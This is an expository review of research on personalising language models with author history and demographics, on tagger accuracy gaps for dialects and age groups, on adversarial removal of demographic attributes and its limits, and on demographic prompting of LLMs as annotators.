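Like Flek, *Large Human Language Models* looks beyond groups to individuals, and it proposes training language models on each author's texts together. An ordinary language model of the GPT type learns to predict each word w_i from the words before it in the same text, and so estimates

Pr(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1})

Human language modelling adds the author's earlier texts, U:

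Pr(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}, U)

If a person has been posting about a knee operation and a new post begins "Back to the", the next word is more likely to be "hospital" and less likely to be "office".

In *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), again including Hovy, compared models that use group attributes, individual history or both. Their model of individuals, HaRT, is a modified GPT-2 that processes an author's posts in blocks and updates a vector summarising the author after each block. For the combination, they also trained HaRT to predict the author's age. For group attributes alone, they used an age-adapted BERT from Hung and colleagues. The baseline was a GPT-2 adapted to social media without any information about authors.

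| Task | No author information | Group | Individual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's age (correlation) | 0.839 | – | 0.868 | 0.890 |
| Author's openness (correlation) | 0.521 | – | 0.619 | 0.658 |
| Stance of a tweet (F1) | 68.60 | – | 71.10 | 70.82 |
| Topic of a review, authors under 35 (F1) | 69.77 | 69.30 | 69.84 | 69.21 |
| Topic of a review, authors over 45 (F1) | 65.43 | 65.00 | 65.65 | 64.52 |
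| Age group from one review (F1) | 63.93 | 64.10 | 64.33 | 62.56 |

The combination did best at predicting facts about a person from many posts. The result in the age row is not very surprising, since the model had trained on that task. The openness row is more interesting because training to predict age also improved predictions of a personality trait.

Hovy's promise was mainly about tasks like those in the other four rows, where the system classifies a single text. The individual model scored highest on all four, but its lead over the baseline was not statistically significant. Only the stance task could test whether an author's earlier texts help, because the data for the three review tasks contain none, and even the stance task had earlier tweets for only some authors. Adding age to the individual model lowered all four scores.

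Author history had a clearer effect on next-word prediction, which researchers measure with perplexity. A perplexity of 36 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely words. The baseline scored 36.4, and HaRT, which uses author history, scored 28.2. Training HaRT to predict age as well worsened its score to 31.8.

### Author context in a larger model

This size of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A much larger model has learned from so many writers that it might not need an author's history. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, tested this with Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. They trained one version further on about 7 million texts by 117,656 authors, joining each author's texts, in chronological order where they knew the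 dates.

In their first experiment, Soni and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a simple linear classifier on its output. In the table, "author-trained" means the version trained on joined texts. The last column is a control, a version they trained on the same corpus with each text kept separate. The scores are F1, except for age, where they are correlations.

| Task | Original, text alone | Original, earlier texts added | Author-trained, earlier texts added | Control, text alone |
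|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 57.99 | 55.06 | 58.48 | 58.31 |
| Business reviews | 65.99 | 63.37 | 66.80 | 65.64 |
| Book reviews | 59.90 | 57.80 | 61.88 | 61.18 |
| Electronics reviews | 59.06 | 57.61 | 60.93 | 60.22 |
| Stance | 64.29 | 62.96 | 67.08 | 69.25 |
| Sentiment | 62.01 | 61.40 | 62.93 | 63.17 |
| Occupation | 47.48 | 53.59 | 54.73 | 50.61 |
| Age | 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.835 |

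Putting earlier texts in front of the new one lowered the original model's score on all six tasks about a single text. Soni and colleagues suggest that the model could not make effective use of so much extra material. This is plausible because, for these tasks, the classifier gets only the model's internal vector at the last token (word or part of a word) of the new text, and that vector also reflects the earlier texts. If the author hated the last film and loved this one, the vector may mix evidence about both, which a linear classifier can do little to separate. The scores for age and occupation both rose, because these are traits of the person and every earlier text is useful evidence for them.

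Author training turned the losses into gains over the original model with the text alone, and five of the eight gains were significant. But part of the improvement came from the corpus. Compared with the control, the gains on reviews shrank to 0.2 to 1.2 points, and the scores for stance and sentiment were lower.

The larger gains came from fine-tuning, in which Soni and colleagues adjusted the language model itself to each task:

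| Task | Original, text alone | Original, earlier texts added | Author-trained, earlier texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.40 | 67.52 | 67.05 |
| Business reviews | 70.93 | 74.36 | 73.36 |
| Book reviews | 65.32 | 69.22 | 69.43 |
| Electronics reviews | 65.26 | 68.84 | 68.22 |
| Stance | 71.37 | 69.09 | 70.77 |
| Sentiment | 76.44 | 76.07 | 75.25 |
| Occupation | 52.45 | 52.28 | 57.50 |
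| Age | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

An author's earlier texts improved the original model's scores on all four kinds of review, by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Once the model could learn which parts of the history to use, the special author training added little. Predictions of stance and sentiment did not improve, but more than half of the authors in those data sets have only one text, so there was little history to use.

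On occupation, earlier texts probably help the original model as well as the author-trained one. In two repeat runs from other random starting points, the original model scored about 55.5 with earlier texts and about 50.5 without them. The first run, in which only the author-trained model improved, was probably unlucky. In the repeats, author training added only another point or half a point.

Gains of three or four points on reviews are large compared with the half point from gender, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. Because the task is to predict star ratings, earlier reviews may help by showing whether a customer is hard to please, without making the model better at interpreting the customer's words. Soni and colleagues report one case in which a history full of complaints led the model to predict one star for a four-star review. A model that has learned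 a customer's habits may therefore be more accurate on average but still misjudge reviews that depart from those habits.

### Predicting readers instead of authors

Related studies concern annotators, the people who read and label texts. Two annotators can disagree about whether a comment is offensive without either being wrong, so a model might predict their ratings better if it were given information about them. These studies do not directly test Hovy's 2018 claim, which concerns authors, but they offer another comparison between group labels and knowledge of individuals.

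*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which Hovy also co-wrote, combined five data sets into a collection called DEMO. It contains 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people in the United States, who judged intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to predict each person's rating. The model received either the text alone or the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary number identifying the annotator, or both.

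When the test used new texts but familiar annotators, the four attributes improved predictions on every task. The personal number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to it made almost no difference. When the annotators were new, the personal number could not help, and the attributes gave a negligible gain over the text alone. If the model had learned how age or education affects ratings, that knowledge should have carried over to new people of the same age or education.

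To find out why attributes had helped with familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues separated people with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. In the intimacy data, for example, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less. Predictions improved most for annotators with unique combinations and did not improve consistently for those with common ones. The model had apparently used rare combinations to identify individual annotators. This cannot explain Hovy's 2015 results, because very large numbers of reviewers shared each label in that study.

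A model can use an author's earlier texts even if that author was not in its training data. A personal number, by contrast, works only for annotators whose past ratings the model has learned from, and not always even then. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that their results conflict with those of Fleisig and two colleagues, who found in 2023 that attributes improved predictions of individual ratings, while personal numbers did worse than the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues do not resolve the conflict, but suggest that future work examine differences in the data sets and model designs.

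## Measurements of bias and attempts to correct it

Hovy promised fairer tools as well as more accurate ones. He mentioned two kinds of bias. Tools can work badly for some groups, for which he cited two studies he had co-written, and models can exaggerate an imbalance already in their data, for which he cited a study of image recognition.

### Unequal accuracy

Both studies of text concern part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Programs that analyse sentences further often start from these labels, so a tagger's mistakes carry over into their analysis.

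In *Tagging performance correlates with author age* (2015), Hovy and Anders Søgaard tested taggers on 600 English sentences from Trustpilot and found more mistakes in sentences by authors under 35 than in those by authors over 45. Li, Baldwin and Cohn trained a neural tagger on the same data in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (2018). It labelled 91.4% of the older authors' words correctly and 89.9% of the younger authors', so its error rate was about 17% higher for the younger group. Its accuracy for women and men differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

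Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*, found a much larger gap for African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They collected tweets with spellings that reflect its pronunciation, such as "skreet" for "street" and "brotha" for "brother". An annotator labelled 100 sentences with such spellings and 100 without, and the researchers compared three taggers with the annotator's labels:

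| Tagger | AAVE sentences | Other sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, trained on newspaper text | 61.4% | 74.5% | 13.1 |
| GATE, adapted to Twitter | 79.1% | 83.3% | 4.2 |
| ARK, adapted to Twitter | 77.5% | 77.9% | 0.4 |

The way the researchers picked the sentences probably adds to the gap. Every AAVE sentence contains at least one unusual spelling, and in a ten-word tweet a mistake on "brotha" alone lowers accuracy by ten points. The researchers also did not know who wrote each tweet. They estimate that about one in twenty uses of "bafroom" came from people quoting or discussing the dialect. The table therefore shows how well taggers handle certain spellings, which is only a rough guide to how well they work for Black Americans.

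The two Twitter taggers have much smaller gaps, which suggests that more suitable training text can remove a good deal of the inequality without labelling authors by group. ARK is almost equally accurate on the two kinds of sentence, but GATE is more accurate on AAVE, so a developer who chose the tagger with the smallest gap would give AAVE speakers the less accurate of the two.

Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, call the wider problem exclusion. A statistical model works less well for people who are underrepresented in its training texts, because it processes new texts as if they came from the same population. They argue that products built on such models deepen existing inequalities, for example if language technology is easier to use for white men from California than for women or for people of Latino or Arab descent. The tagging studies support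 the claim that models work less well for underrepresented groups. It is plausible that tagging errors lead to social harm, but neither study measured this.

One remedy they suggest is to discard some texts by the overrepresented group. A developer with 900 texts by older authors and 100 by younger ones could drop 800 of the older authors' texts. The model would no longer favour older people's usage merely because it is more common in the data, but it would still have only 100 texts to learn younger people's usage from.

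### Exaggerated imbalances

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied programs that describe what people in photographs are doing. They measured the gender balance of an activity as

b(activity, man) = c(activity, man) / (c(activity, man) + c(activity, woman))

where c counts the images with that combination. In the training images of cooking, the cook was a man 33% of the time. In the trained model's predictions, the figure fell to 16%. Such models combine what is visible with what usually goes together. If a cook's gender is hard to make out, "woman" is the safer guess, and a model that makes the safer guess every time will predict more women than there are.

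The predictions exaggerated the gender imbalance in the training data by an average of 5 percentage points across all activities, and by 3.6 points in a second task, recognising objects. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions for the whole test set together, so that each gender ratio would stay within 0.05 of the ratio in training. This cut the average exaggeration by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the share of men rose only from 16% to 20%. Even a perfect correction of this kind would leave men as a third of the cooks, because it restores the imbalance of the training data without reducing it.

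These results concern people in pictures. They support Hovy's general remark that current methods can increase bias, but they don't show that text tools do this to authors.

### Hiding the author's group

Hovy suggested adversarial training as a remedy. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns the text into a vector. The network uses this vector for its main task, while a second model, the adversary, uses it to predict an attribute such as gender. The adversary is trained to minimise its prediction error, L_attr, and the network is trained to minimise L_task − λL_attr, where L_task is the error on the main task and λ sets the weight of the adversary's error. During training, the encoder receives corrections from both the main task and the adversary, but the program reverses the sign of the adversary's corrections, so each one makes the attribute harder to predict. If the adversary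 ends up no better than chance, a developer may conclude that the vector no longer reveals gender.

Li and colleagues used this method to hide age and gender from their tagger. The accuracy gap between age groups fell from 1.5 to 0.3 points, and accuracy rose to 92.3% for older authors and 92.0% for younger ones. Accuracy on a separate collection of AAVE texts also rose, from 71.7% to 77.0%.

Hiding the attributes may not have caused these good results. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra penalty acted as a regulariser, keeping the network from memorising quirks of a small training set. The AAVE result makes this more likely, because they had hidden age and gender, not race or dialect. A useful control would have been an adversary that guessed random labels. If the gap had shrunk just as much with this adversary, hiding age could not have been the reason.

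In a second experiment, they trained a model to predict the star ratings of Trustpilot reviews while hiding age, gender and country. The table shows how often the adversary guessed each attribute correctly:

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 57.8% | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| Gender | 62.3% | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Country | 20.0% | 53.4% | 28.1% |

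Predictions of the ratings were as good as before. But the network used to test the vectors was the one the encoder had been trained to defeat. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) points out that this risks overestimating privacy.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how large the error can be. They trained models to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. When the adversary's accuracy had fallen to about 50%, which is chance for two equally common groups, they froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design, called the attacker, on the encoder's vectors.

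| Task | Hidden attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | −2.7 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | +0.3 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | −1.9 |
| Mention | Age group | 59.4% | 57.3% | −2.2 |

The encoder is trained against only its current adversary, so a new network can detect clues that the old one did not. Some of these clues were rare words, which were probably too infrequent for training to neutralise. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could no longer learn its main task.

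A rate of 56% is nearly harmless for one tweet, but an attacker with 101 tweets by the same person could take a majority vote. If the errors were independent, the vote would be right about 89% of the time. Errors on one person's tweets are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a small leak per text can still expose someone who writes a lot.

The race labels make this a hard test. An earlier program inferred them from the author's location and words, so they partly reflect dialect, which is hard to hide in a text.

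Adversarial training helped more when the data were unbalanced. Elazar and Goldberg built a training set in which the two racial groups were unevenly distributed between positive and negative tweets, so that a model could use race as a shortcut to sentiment. They compare such data to a set of CVs with too few women managers. The attacker recovered race 73.5% of the time after ordinary training and 60.6% after adversarial training, while accuracy on sentiment fell from 79.5% to 76.8%. A developer might well accept that loss of 2.7 points to weaken the shortcut.

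Even hiding group membership perfectly would not guarantee equal accuracy across groups. If half the reviews in each age group are favourable, and a classifier marks half of each group's reviews as favourable, its answers contain no information about age. It could still be right about 90% of the older authors' reviews and only 60% of the younger authors'. Adversarial training therefore suits the second kind of bias, in which a model relies on group membership, better than it suits exclusion.

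### When to use a group and when to hide it

Hovy's agenda leaves open when to use an author's demographic group and when to hide it, but the purpose of the system can often settle the question. Hiding the group is reasonable when it should not influence the outcome, as in hiring, credit and insurance, which are Elazar and Goldberg's examples. Using it is reasonable when it helps the system understand what a person means and the person benefits from being understood. One product may need to do both. For example, a program that screens recorded job interviews has to transcribe a candidate's dialect correctly, but its ranking of the candidates should not depend on that dialect.

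To hide a group, a developer still has to collect data about it. Both the adversary and the attacker used to check the result learn from labelled examples. If authors haven't supplied these labels, someone has to guess them, and Hovy and Spruit raise several objections to guessing.

The first objection is that the guesses are sometimes wrong. An e-mail that congratulates someone on retiring on their 30th birthday is merely funny, but the same method, trained on different data, will guess religion or sexual orientation. Acting on false guesses can also confirm prejudices about a group. Hovy and Spruit reply that developers should ask whether a false answer would be worse than none, let the system decline to answer, and require a minimum level of confidence. This reduces errors, but it works best for people who write as the model expects their group to write. A woman whose reviews resemble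 those of most men will get no answer or a confidently wrong one, so the objection about stereotyping still applies.

A correct guess about an author can do more harm to privacy than a wrong one. Analysis of writing style can expose an anonymous dissident, and a confidence threshold only makes the exposure more reliable. Removing names isn't enough either. Li and colleagues note that AOL released search logs without names in 2006, and the searches still identified many of the users. They suggest that a phone could send a company adversarially trained vectors instead of the text, but they offer no formal guarantee, and the attacker's success shows why a guarantee would matter. Where practical, it is better to ask people for the information and let them refuse. People can also protect themselves by changing their wording. Hovy mentions earlier work that disguises an author's gender by replacing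 typically male or female words, and suggests that his group vectors could help choose the replacements.

Hovy and Spruit also worry that if studies keep finding a group's language hard to process, readers may come to think of the group as abnormal. The dialect experiment suggests it is fairer to attribute the difficulty to how the tagger was trained, since a tagger trained on newspapers did poorly on dialect sentences, while one adapted to Twitter handled them almost as well as other sentences.

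### Telling a language model whose view to take

Developers now often use large language models to rate texts in place of human annotators. In sociodemographic prompting, they tell the model to answer as a person with certain attributes would. Research on this practice mostly concerns annotators, so it shows whose judgments a model reproduces but reveals little about how the model treats the people who wrote the texts.

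Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the models' ratings with 43,402 human judgments of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, all from the DEMO collection. In one example, four men and four women rated a comment from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive), and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rated it as a man and as a woman:

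| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, told to answer as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama, told to answer as a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

The men and women have the same average rating, although the men agree and the women are divided. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions with the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. With P_k as the model's total probability for the first k options and Q_k as the group's,

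s = 1 − (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|) / 4

A score of 1 is a perfect match. For the men, the differences are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which gives a score of 0.91. For the women, the score is 0.67. Without a profile, Llama's answers would score about 0.76 for the men and 0.64 for the women, so both profiles helped here, but the male one far more.

Without a profile, every model matched college-educated annotators best. All the base models, which were trained only to predict text, matched White annotators better than Black and Asian ones. So did most of the instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests. The average difference in match between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A difference of 0.089 amounts to moving about a third of the probability one step on the scale.

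Each text has only about six ratings, so a group's distribution for one text may come from just one or two people. Such distributions are harder to match, which could put smaller groups at a disadvantage. When the researchers evened out the number of raters, the gaps shrank, but the order stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models and most of the base models.

Naming a group helped base models match every group a little better. With instruction-tuned models, it improved the match for White annotators and men but worsened it for Black and Asian annotators and women. The largest drops were on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women. Larger models were no better at using a profile.

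On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Telling them to answer as a woman changed their ratings by 0.039, although women's actual ratings differed from the average by only 0.003. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt evokes a stereotype of people who take offence easily.

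That explains the result for women well. For Black annotators, the models shifted in the right direction but too far. They had also rated offensiveness too high to begin with, so even a shift of the correct size would have taken them further from the human ratings. Part of the harm therefore comes from a general error unrelated to the group. The apparent successes also come partly from a general error. Models rated politeness too low, and profiles mostly raised their ratings, which improved the match even though only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group really differed.

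Adding more attributes does not solve the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (July 2026), Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim tried every combination of the available attributes with five open models on five tasks. They measured agreement using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On toxicity, Mistral's score rose from 0.276 without a profile to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Agreement generally peaked at one to three attributes, and the full set of eight was never best on that task. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes, and naming the annotator's race lowered Llama's score from 0.349 to 0.252.

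Selection partly explains the peak. Eight attributes form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three but only one full set, and the best of 56 scores will usually beat a single score even if the attributes have no effect. The fall on politeness is firmer evidence because it compares one specific prompt with using no profile.

The emotion task comes closest to Hovy's original concern with authors, because its data come from a survey in which people described emotional events in their own lives. Including the person's age in the prompt raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 points and Qwen's by 3.8, while every demographic prompt made Gemma and DeepSeek less accurate.
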